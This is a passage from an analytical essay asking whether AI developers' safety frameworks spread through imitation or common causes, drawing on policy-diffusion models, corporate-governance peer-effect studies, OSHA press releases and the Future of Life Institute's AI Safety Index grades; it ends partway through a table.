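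Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) showed in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* that the problem can arise without a dramatic outside event. In their model, governments choose policies knowing their ideological position but not their practical benefits. A government that tries a new policy in the first period learns how well it works, and can then keep or drop it in the second.

The three authors solved the model twice, once with governments that learn only from their own experience and once with governments that also learn from each other's. The results were similar, and they concluded from this that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Even without learning from each other, governments with similar politics will find the same experiments worth trying, so they will tend to try them at about the same time. Each will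 then keep what works and drop what doesn't. Similar states will therefore tend to adopt policies together, and successful policies will outlast failures, as we would expect if governments were learning from their neighbours.

The versions differ in places. According to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the article, governments are less willing to experiment when they can watch others, because waiting gives them the results without the risk. An AI developer that expects to find out from Anthropic what a classifier costs has the same reason to wait. Learning from others could therefore delay adoption at first, so a long gap between the leader and the rest doesn't prove that nobody was watching. The notes also criticize the article's proposed tests as so subtle that they may be nearly impossible to apply.

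To find a more practical sign, Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, simulated 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. Each state started with the worse of two policies and repeatedly chose between them. In one scenario, states learned only from their own experience. In the other, they gave more weight to their neighbours' experience. The results supported the warning that researchers can mistake clusters of adoption for diffusion.

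Reversals were a better sign of copying. Adam found that states which learned from each other changed policy and then changed it back, even under the same government, and he proposes this volatility as a mark of genuine diffusion. One of his real examples is the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which joined a national spelling reform in 1996, passed a law to undo it in 1998 and joined the other states in a similar reform in 2006.

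For AI, this suggests focusing less on the first versions of the twelve frameworks and more on later revisions. It would be more informative to see a developer drop a safeguard and then restore it under the same leadership, as it learned how rivals were faring, than to see another first framework. The test applies imperfectly to AI because developers mostly can't see how well each policy works, as Adam's states could.

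Gilardi (2010) thought the view Volden and his co-authors took of the evidence on learning might be "excessively gloomy", but he agreed that the evidence usually can't distinguish between learning, competition and emulation.

### Designs that can separate them

The most convincing studies find something that changes one firm's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its peers, then check whether the peers respond. One example is a close shareholder vote on whether to adopt a governance rule. Companies where the proposal won 51% of the vote should be much like those where it won 49%, because a few votes could have changed the result. Researchers can then compare what the rivals of each group do next. A scandal or a fashion should affect both sets of rivals about equally, so a difference between them points to a peer effect.

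This method needs many close votes, and its results apply only to companies where the vote was close. It isn't much use for studying safety frameworks, because executives and boards approve them.

Laws that bind only some firms can also help separate copying from a common cause. A new law might force company A to disclose something but not cover company B, a peer of A, or company C, which has no tie to A. If B then increases its disclosure more than C does, that suggests peer influence. The method fails if the law affects B by some other route, for example because B expects to be covered next year and prepares early.

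California's SB 53 might help researchers tell copying from a common cause. According to the extracts that METR reproduces, the law requires a "large frontier developer" to write and publish a framework, while some of its other duties apply to all frontier developers. A researcher could test whether developers outside the "large" group write frameworks sooner if they have close ties to companies inside it. The twelve existing frameworks can't help with that test because they all predate the law, but changes made to their content since then might.

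A third design uses the peers of peers. Suppose developer A watches B, and B watches C, but A doesn't watch C. Something that happens only to C, such as a new rule in its home country, can then affect A only through B. If the rule leads B to raise its safeguards by 10 points on some scale, and A then raises its own by 2, the peer effect of B on A is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. The rule is an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes what the peer does and affects the firm being studied only through that peer. Blume, Brock and colleagues cover such instruments in their survey of the reflection problem.

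The design works because the firms don't all have the same peers. Cohen-Cole (2004) similarly argued that Manski's problem is a special case and goes away when people care about more than one reference group. Frontier developers are close to that special case because nearly all of them watch the same few leaders, which makes it hard to find a peer's peer that isn't also a peer.

### What the order of the frameworks can tell us

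Without such a design, the remaining evidence is the order in which the frameworks appeared. The main explanations predict different orders, and none matches the whole sequence.

| Explanation | Who should come next after Anthropic | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying through closeness | Firms that share its city, industry body or former staff | OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third | Microsoft, a co-founder of the Frontier Model Forum, came after Naver and Magic |
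| Copying through rivalry | Its most direct competitors | OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third | Meta and xAI came after Naver and Magic |
| A shared trait, such as very capable models | The other leading developers | OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third | Meta and xAI came after Naver and Magic |
| A common deadline | Anyone, in a bunch around the deadline | Seven frameworks in fifteen days | Three frameworks came before the Seoul summit, and eight signatories published none |

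The early order is probably not an accident. If the eleven followers had come in random order, the chance of OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking the next two places would have been 1 in 55. But three of the four explanations predict that result, so it doesn't help us choose among those three. Later safeguards give some support to the shared-trait explanation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) record in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that Google DeepMind strengthened its protections against biological misuse because of its own test results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

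Bengio and colleagues also note that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Such rapid growth can look like contagion even when companies planned their releases well in advance. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) reported that 13 more companies had signalled that they would release frameworks by February 2025. Because most of the February group had announced their plans months earlier, their releases are unlikely to have prompted one another.

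The deadline wasn't independent of the early adopters, though. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the three frameworks that already existed. In the linear model, the shock $s$ would then partly depend on what earlier firms had done. A researcher who treated Seoul as a purely outside event would count some of Anthropic's influence as the government's.

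The companies that never published a framework are ambiguous evidence in the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had one. This could be because they were located far from the companies that published first, or because they answered to a different government. The other five signatories without a framework were not Chinese, so distance from California can't be the whole reason either.

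Twelve adopters are too few to tell copying from a common cause. Anthropic adopted first, which leaves eleven decisions to explain. Seven came within a single fortnight, and their order probably reflects little more than when each company's legal review finished. The other four are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic. An event-history model would have to estimate the effects of location, shared institutions, shared staff, rivalry and capability from those four, and for OpenAI all five factors predict the same outcome.

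Data on more companies would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't solve the reflection problem, which Manski treats as separate from sample size. He recommends starting with what we can conclude from the data alone, then adding assumptions one at a time. All eleven followers had published frameworks by the end of February 2025. Nobody knows how many would have done so if Anthropic hadn't, so its example could account for anywhere from none to all eleven. If we assume that the seven companies that published in February would have met the deadline regardless, the maximum falls to four. But that assumption is doubtful if Anthropic's policy influenced the Seoul commitments themselves.

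## Do firms in other industries copy their peers' governance?

Researchers who study other industries have followed thousands of companies rather than twelve adopters. Some studies use a close vote or a new state law to help separate copying from a common cause. Most of the research finds that companies do copy each other's governance, meaning the rules for how a company is run and who can hold its managers to account. The evidence that copying makes companies behave better is much weaker.

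### Shared directors and shared cities

Many of these studies look at board interlocks, which form when one person sits on the boards of two companies. Shi (2025) notes that well-qualified directors often serve on several boards and help spread information and strategies between them. A director who has watched one company adopt a new rule can tell another board how it went.

*Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) compares how two practices spread among large American companies during a wave of hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply when an unwelcome bidder builds up a large stake, which makes the takeover much more expensive. A golden parachute promises a large payment to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Poison pills spread quickly through directors who sat on more than one company's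 board, while golden parachutes spread slowly among companies located near each other.

Poison pills and golden parachutes were responses to the same threat in the same decade, so the threat alone can't explain why they spread differently. Davis and Greve argue that a company's network determines which role models it sees and what standards of appropriateness it learns. A director could recommend a pill to a second board as a way to get shareholders a better price. A parachute was harder to recommend because it most obviously benefited executives, and whether it seemed acceptable probably depended more on what other companies in the same city were doing.

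The study's main weakness is that companies do not come to share directors or cities at random. Companies that already favoured takeover defences may have recruited directors who favoured them too, and neighbouring companies may have used the same lawyers.

The result may also be out of date. Chu and Davis (2016) studied the network of shared directors in the United States after it had thinned, and found that ties to earlier adopters no longer explained how practices spread. They weren't sure whether new practices still spread quickly and widely, but if they did, they had to spread some other way.

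Governance practices can spread between companies through shared investors. *Traveling Governance Effect of Shareholder Activism* looks at clawbacks, rules that let a company take back pay it has already given its executives. It reports that companies tended to follow others in adopting clawbacks when the same activist investors held large stakes in both, and that shared industries, locations or directors didn't account for this.

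*Peer Group Governance* (2026) also examines how companies publicly cite their peers to defend their own rules or resist changing them. In one example, a company defended its limit on which shareholders could call a special meeting by pointing out that more than 65% of its 23 chosen peers either set the threshold at 25% of shares or higher, or gave shareholders no such right. An AI developer could similarly cite its rivals as a reason not to strengthen a safeguard.

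### Rivals and close shareholder votes

Rivals can copy each other without sharing a director or an investor. Cao, Liang and Zhan tested this in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (2019), using shareholder votes on proposals such as cuts to greenhouse gas emissions. They compared the rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed with the rivals of companies where one narrowly failed.

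The 2017 working paper covers 1,407 votes held between 1997 and 2011, and 3,452 American public companies that competed with the companies holding the votes. Cao and colleagues identified rivals by the similarity of the product descriptions in their annual filings. They measured each rival's behaviour in the year after the vote using scores from the ratings firm KLD, adjusted to run from −4 to +4. Rivals scored about 0.16 points higher after a proposal narrowly passed than after one narrowly failed, a gap of more than 30% of the standard deviation. Companies that were similar in size and finances but sold different products showed no significant difference.

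Rivals also copied the specific kind of change. After votes on environmental proposals, only their environmental scores rose significantly, and after votes on employee relations, only their employee scores did. It's hard to see why a general trend toward corporate responsibility would produce that pattern.

KLD records strengths, such as a recycling programme or a substantial environmental report, separately from concerns, such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators. The rivals' strengths increased, but their concerns didn't detectably fall, so they seem to have started new initiatives without doing less harm. An AI developer could similarly respond to a rival by publishing a longer safety report without changing what its models will help people do.

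The main weakness is the small number of close votes. Cao and colleagues used only 135 for their main estimate, and many rivals were responding to the same vote, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of companies suggests. They also defined "close" broadly, as within 15.6 percentage points of 50%, so a proposal with 36% support counted. To allow for this, they fitted a trend on each side of 50% and measured the gap between the trends at that threshold. The result held up in narrower ranges.

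The votes weren't binding either. On one measure, narrowly passing a proposal raised the chance that the company would carry it out by only about 10%. Rivals responded more strongly when the company did carry it out, but they also responded to some passed proposals that the company didn't carry out. This suggests that an AI developer's public commitment could influence rivals before anyone knows whether the developer will keep it.

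In 2017, Cao and colleagues thought rivals' copying was mostly herding, in which companies follow others without working out whether it will pay. Over the three days around a vote, rivals' shares returned 0.58% less when the proposal narrowly passed than when it narrowly failed, while shares of the voting company's alliance partners returned 1.17% more. In the 2019 version, they instead called the copying a strategic response to a competitive threat, because the shares of rivals that would find it hardest to catch up did worst. The votes are fairly good evidence that rivals respond, but they don't show why.

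### State laws and the companies they didn't cover

Foroughi, Marcus and colleagues (2022), in *Peer effects in corporate governance practices*, also studied shared directors, but with a better way of ruling out a common cause. They used universal demand laws, which some American states passed and others didn't. These laws require shareholders who want to sue a company's directors on its behalf to ask the board to act first, even if the board is very unlikely to agree. The laws were supposed to make such suits harder to bring, leaving managers freer to protect themselves.

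The four researchers asked whether companies outside these states also changed if they shared directors with companies inside them. They counted only links that existed before the law passed, so the links couldn't have been a response to it. The data cover 1989 to 2005.

In a 2021 summary under the same title, Marcus reports the effect using an entrenchment index, which counts rules that make managers harder to remove. When the laws raised the index of a company's peers by one point, the company's own index rose by 0.333 points. Most of the increase came from poison pills and classified boards, on which only some directors face election each year.

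This number is an estimate of $\beta$, the peer effect in the linear model that illustrated the reflection problem. In that model, copying multiplies the direct effect of an outside shock by:

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta} = \frac{1}{1-0.333} \approx 1.5$$

A law that directly raised every company's index by one point would therefore raise it by about one and a half points in total, once companies had responded to each other. This assumes that influence would be equally strong if every company affected every other, whereas shared directors link only some companies. Still, a peer effect of this size would be useful to anyone trying to spread a safeguard.

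Marcus thinks companies were learning through their directors. The effect was strongest when the shared director sat on the governance committee, and weaker when the rest of the board already had experience, particularly of takeover attempts. Directors also had more influence if their other company had started with few entrenching rules, and so had probably seen more change. But Marcus acknowledges that career incentives could produce similar results. If boards start to prefer directors who are friendly to management, directors have a reason to build that reputation wherever they serve.

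The most serious challenge to the peer effect comes from *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, in which Donelson, Kettell and colleagues found that universal demand laws had no meaningful effect on these lawsuits between 1996 and 2015. They also found no evidence that the laws changed governance at the companies they covered. If they are right, it is unclear what change other firms could have copied. Foroughi and colleagues' estimate divides by the change that the law caused at the peers, so it is unreliable if that change is close to zero.

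The two datasets overlap for only ten years, which might explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the 0.333 figure is much less reliable than three decimal places imply.

### A bad practice that spread in secret

Directors can also spread misconduct. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. Some American companies backdated their options to a day when the price had been lower, so the executive started with a gain that investors didn't know about.

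*Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby, 2009) examines how backdating spread to many companies across many industries. Sharing a director with a known backdating company increased a company's chance of starting to backdate by about a third of the average probability in the sample. For example, if the average were 9%, a shared director would add about 3 percentage points.

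Backdating is a useful case because it was secret, so a company couldn't learn about it from a rival's annual report. Bizjak and colleagues argue that so many companies were unlikely to have each invented the practice independently, so someone probably told them about it. The unpublished know-how behind misuse classifiers may spread in the same way, although building a classifier is much harder than falsifying a date.

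The weakness is again that companies choose their directors. A board that tolerates aggressive pay practices may recruit people who have tolerated them elsewhere, so a shared director may reflect the company's existing attitudes rather than introduce the practice. Law firms may also have spread backdating. Dechow, in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread*, found that the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher at companies whose law firm had another client that backdated. For a company with a 10% chance otherwise, that would mean a chance of roughly 15% to 17%. The difference remained after accounting for shared directors and location.

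Dechow hypothesises that executives became desensitised when their lawyers told them that other companies were doing it. Similarly, an executive at an AI developer may find it easier to approve shorter safety testing after hearing from a trusted adviser that other developers have shortened theirs.

### Responsible Care

In all of these cases, researchers asked whether a company adopted a practice. For the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, they can also ask the harder question of what companies did after adopting it, because the US government collected data on this.

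The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created the programme in October 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed, partly because of a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

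Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of work companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. For example, they required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check these assessments. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

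King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They measured each plant's toxic releases from its reports to a federal inventory, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared the plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

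The companies that joined the programme polluted more than average for their line of business, and they didn't clean up faster than non-members after joining. On the measure that compares similar plants, they improved by 0.045 points a year less, about a ninth of a standard deviation. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the programme began and by only about 2 points among members.

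This is better evidence that the programme failed to help its members than that it made them worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic releases were only one of the programme's concerns, and members might have done better on others, such as worker accidents or spills.

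King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped more outside the association than inside it, by drawing public attention to companies that hadn't joined and so putting pressure on them.

Their main explanation is opportunism. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a respectable label, and once it has the label, it may face less pressure to improve. If every member follows the same code, outsiders also find it harder to tell which ones are serious. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, since companies that did nothing to improve their industry's reputation still share in it.

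King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and government regulation limited competition among them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

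King and Lenox therefore suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and have enough access to know what is going on. A single comparison of two industries can't establish this, because nuclear power differed in several ways at once. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

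The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle, in the article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. This suggests that the industry no longer thought self-assessment was enough, though it doesn't prove that the outside checks worked.

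### Where AI developers are similar and where they differ

Shared directors probably do little to spread practices between frontier developers, because the developers compete directly and American antitrust law restricts people from sitting on the boards of competing companies. A study by Donelson, Hutzler and Rhodes, summarised in National Affairs' *Bossing the corporation*, found that after the government announced its first major enforcement action, directors shared between competitors became more likely than others to leave, and new directors became less likely to create such links. The evidence on shared directors may therefore apply better to an AI developer and its suppliers or customers than to two AI developers.

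Other channels from these studies could still connect rivals. Two developers can share a law firm or an investor, and people can move between them. The studies of backdating and clawbacks suggest looking at advisers and owners as well as staff, though neither shows how well these channels would spread a safeguard that requires a lot of money and engineering time.

Cao and colleagues found the effect mainly where competitors' products were most alike, which fits AI developers because frontier models are close substitutes for many customers. But the studies of votes and laws concern publicly traded companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic developed as private companies with unusual governance. Their safety policies haven't depended on close shareholder votes. They also had no public investors to mark down their shares when a rival moved first, so that source of pressure was weaker.

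As with chemical companies, a disaster at one AI developer could damage the reputation of all of them. This gives developers a reason to raise standards together, but also to manage public opinion together, which is cheaper. Their safety frameworks also look a lot like the Responsible Care codes, because developers choose their own thresholds, do much of the assessment themselves and can usually satisfy a general commitment in several ways.

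The small number of AI developers should make self-regulation easier, as it did for nuclear operators, because each company can watch the others and has a larger stake in the industry's reputation. But unlike nuclear operators, AI developers compete fiercely and have mostly lacked a regulator with the knowledge and power to shut down an unsafe operation. New laws in California and the European Union add some outside pressure, but requiring a company to publish a framework is much weaker than having the power to inspect its work and stop it.

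The biggest difference may be what outsiders can measure. King and Lenox could show that joining did not mean improving because federal law made thousands of plants, members or not, report their emissions in a common format. AI developers have no comparable public record of, for example, how often each company's safeguards fail against the same set of attacks. Without one, a researcher can count the developers that have adopted a framework but can't tell whether they have become safer than those that haven't.

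## Does a rival's good or bad record put pressure on other firms?

Public records such as the federal inventory of toxic releases may put pressure on the companies they cover. Once anyone can look up a firm's safety record, competitors can compare it with their own, and customers, staff and regulators can compare firms. In the two main accounts of how this could lead a firm to change, either the firm itself notices that it has fallen behind or someone else notices and penalizes it.

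### Falling behind and being compared

Henrich Greve, who co-wrote the study of poison pills and golden parachutes, developed the account that starts with a firm's own performance. Managers rarely know what a good result would be, so they compare the firm with its own past and with similar firms. When it falls short, they look for something to change and become more willing to take risks, but they mostly leave things alone when it's ahead.

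If this account is right, the firms furthest behind should change the most, and leaders may make little effort to improve. But the account applies only to what managers count as performance. An AI company whose executives follow revenue and benchmark scores may not notice that a rival tests its models more thoroughly.

The economist Andrei Shleifer's theory of yardstick competition starts with an outsider. Suppose a regulator oversees several water companies, each the only supplier in its town. The regulator wants them to cut costs but doesn't know how low costs could go. Shleifer's solution is to set each company's price at the average cost of the others:

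$$p_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the price company $i$ may charge, $c_j$ is company $j$'s cost per unit, and $N$ is the number of companies. Say there are three companies, each with a cost of 10. If the first cuts its cost to 8, it can still charge 10, because the other two companies' costs haven't changed, and it keeps the difference of 2 per unit. The other two may now charge only 9, the average of 8 and 10, so they lose 1 per unit until they cut their costs too.

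The same idea could work for safety. Customers and officials can't easily judge whether an AI developer's safeguards are good enough, but they can ask whether they are worse than a rival's. However, the comparison is only relative. If all three water companies keep their costs at 10, each may charge 10 and none of them suffers. If every AI developer tests its models badly, none of them looks bad by comparison. Yardstick competition also needs someone who can penalize the firm that compares poorly, as the regulator does with the water companies.

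### Publicised safety violations

The best evidence that one firm's record affects others comes from workplace safety. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that enforces workplace safety law. In 2009, OSHA began publicising serious violations across the country. It sent a press release to local news outlets and trade publications when a fine exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

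Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff, as Cao and colleagues did with close votes. He looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector near each fined site.

OSHA didn't follow its rule strictly. Among the sites with neighbours within 5 km, a fine just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at neighbours of sites just above the cutoff than at neighbours of sites just below it. If the press releases caused all of that difference, the effect of one press release is:

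$$\frac{-0.40}{0.24} \approx -1.7 \text{ violations per inspection}$$

Inspectors otherwise found about 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The effect extended well beyond 5 km:

| Distance from the publicised site | Fewer violations per inspection | Usual number | Reduction |
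|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | about 36% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | about 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | about 30% |

The 73% figure is the least precise because it rests on 9,761 observations, compared with 390,329 for the widest circle. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from a drop in violations of just under 20% to no violations at all. There is good evidence that neighbours improved, but much weaker evidence that the effect halves between 5 and 10 km.

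Among workplaces within 10 km, Johnson found that the press releases had no effect in counties where few of the inspected workplaces had unions. In counties where more of them did, a press release prevented about three quarters of violations. Johnson argues that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers.

Other outsiders, such as customers, may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

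Employers seem to have acted more from a general fear of exposure than because they learned from the press releases which rules OSHA was checking. If they had mainly been learning what OSHA checked, they should mostly have fixed the problems that inspectors had found at the publicised site. But the number of violations of other rules fell by about as much, although from a higher starting point.

Neither Greve's account nor Shleifer's quite predicts this result. On both accounts, a neighbour's bad record lowers the standard of comparison, so other firms should look better and feel less pressure. Instead, after seeing what happened to a firm that got caught, its neighbours took steps to avoid the same outcome. A scandal at one AI developer could affect its rivals in the same way, but only if they expect someone to inspect them too and penalise them for any problems found. AI researchers rarely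 have unions, but they are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor, which might give them leverage similar to a union's.

Distance would probably matter less for AI. OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers, and the estimated effect was more than twice as large where the main newspaper was small, since small papers were more likely to cover the story. News about OpenAI reaches a developer in Beijing as quickly as one nearby.

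The policy didn't last. According to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), the Trump administration ended it in 2017.

### When a rating agency grades the firms

Unlike press releases, ratings cover good performers as well as bad ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings meant for investors. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

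In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) report that firms given a poor grade when the ratings agency KLD first rated them tended to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated firms or firms with better grades did.

Praise may have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which firms with favourable ratings later performed worse. Both results fit Greve's account, in which laggards search for improvements and leaders relax. But some of this could be regression to the mean, since firms first graded after an unusually dirty or clean year will tend to return to their usual performance whatever they do.

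Sharkey and Bromley asked whether ratings also affect a firm's competitors. They followed the toxic emissions of 252 American firms from 2000 to 2004 and measured how many of each firm's product-market peers KLD had rated. On average, when the rated share of a firm's peers rose by one percentage point, the firm's own emissions were about 6.6% lower. The response depended on the firm's own rating and on its industry:

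| Firm's own rating | Less competitive industry | More competitive industry | Less regulated industry | More regulated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear response | Cut emissions | No clear response | Cut emissions |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions |
| Unrated | No clear response | No clear response | No clear response | Cut emissions |

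Sharkey and Bromley offer several reasons why an unrated firm might respond to its peers' ratings. It might belong to the same professional associations as the rated firms, or use the ratings to find out whom to learn from. It might also expect to be rated soon and start cleaning up beforehand.

The average effect of 6.6% is hard to believe because, taken literally, it implies that a firm's emissions would roughly halve if the share of its peers that are rated rose by ten percentage points. The directions of the effects in the table are probably more reliable than this figure.

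The study also measures how many peers had a rating, not how well those peers performed. Sharkey and Bromley checked whether firms were just following peers that had cut their own emissions. Firms tended to pollute less when their peers polluted less, but Sharkey and Bromley treat this as a sign of shared technology, regulation or market conditions (the reflection problem). The link with ratings remained after they accounted for this. The study is therefore evidence that public comparison puts pressure on a whole group of firms, but weaker evidence on whether one rival's good record does.

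If AI developers behave like these polluters, ratings should influence them more as regulation increases. The heavily regulated industries were the only ones where both poorly rated and unrated firms responded.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

Comparison between firms can also create pressure when the results aren't public. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. The institute sent teams that included staff from other operators to evaluate each plant. It then showed the results to the operators' chief executives when they met, so an executive whose plant was badly run had to sit among peers who knew about it.

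This case combines the two accounts, because the executives could see that they had fallen behind and the outsiders judging them were other operators. Those operators had a strong reason to care, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also had the expertise to tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, which newspaper readers and most investors lack.

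It's hard to know how much the peer review achieved by itself, because the institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI developers have no equivalent system in which, for example, Anthropic staff inspect OpenAI's safeguards and report their findings to a group of chief executives.

### The AI Safety Index

AI developers do receive public safety grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the index was "not to shame anybody", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. For the fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protections for whistleblowers.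 A company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas.

The table shows the grades from the first edition and the latest two.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | D | D− | 0.88 |
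| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the companies with the lowest grades didn't improve more than those with the highest, although they should have if poor grades put pressure on companies. Of the five companies with a D or lower in December, only Meta improved. Alibaba Cloud's grade stayed the same, and Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. None of the three companies with higher grades improved, and OpenAI fell.

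This is no better than chance. If each of the four low scorers whose grade changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least one would have risen with probability 15/16. The falls are weak evidence too, since three or more out of four would happen by chance about 31% of the time. But regression to the mean should have raised the low scorers' grades, and most of them fell anyway.

Meta's improvement is also smaller than it looks. On the institute's scale, a D is worth 1.0 and a D+ is worth 1.3. The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest grade, so Meta reached a D+ by 0.02 points and OpenAI lost its C+ by the same margin.

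Meta also climbed from sixth place to fourth, but it would have done so even if its score had not improved. Its D in December means it scored at least 1.0, and every company below it in July scored less than 0.9.

By the same reasoning, xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53, both more than Meta could have gained. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use, which might have lowered some grades. Both fall under current harms, an area that makes up a sixth of the overall score. To explain all of DeepSeek's fall, its score in that area would have had to drop by about 3.2 points, from roughly an A− to a D−. That isn't plausible, so DeepSeek's scores must have fallen in other areas too.

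The longer record gives more support to the idea that laggards catch up. Between November 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI rose by at least three grade steps, Google DeepMind by at least two and Meta by two, while Anthropic, already in the lead, rose by one. However, Meta started with an F, so its grade couldn't have gone down. The Seoul deadline also fell between those two editions. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, as it had promised to do before the institute had graded anyone.

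Legal deadlines are another possible explanation for more recent changes. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework, but notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI still received an F after doing so.

The grades also partly measure openness. The experts rely mostly on public documents and a survey the institute sends to companies. The five companies that answered it in 2026 have the five highest scores. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not for this one. Answering counts as one of the indicators and gives the experts more evidence, so a company can raise its grade by explaining what it already does. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety practice from poor transparency.

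It's also unclear who would punish a company for an F. OSHA's press releases worked where workers could make demands. A customer choosing an AI model may never see the index, and one who does may still prefer a cheaper or more capable model from a company with a D. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework, although the institute's first recommendation to each of them is to publish one and they could copy the other five companies' frameworks.

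Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the three failing grades but led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened their commitments, including earlier promises to pause development. Yardstick competition is weak in this situation because leaders that retreat together don't fall behind one another. The index can still show the retreat because its experts grade against absolute standards, but a company that looks only at its rank would see no reason to worry.

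### The distance between ordinary and best practice

If developers felt strong pressure to match their rivals, each would adopt the best features of the others' safety frameworks, and the gap between typical and best practice would shrink. Stelling and colleagues measured this gap by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

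The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues then combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%. Even Anthropic would gain 20 points by adopting what its rivals already promise.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
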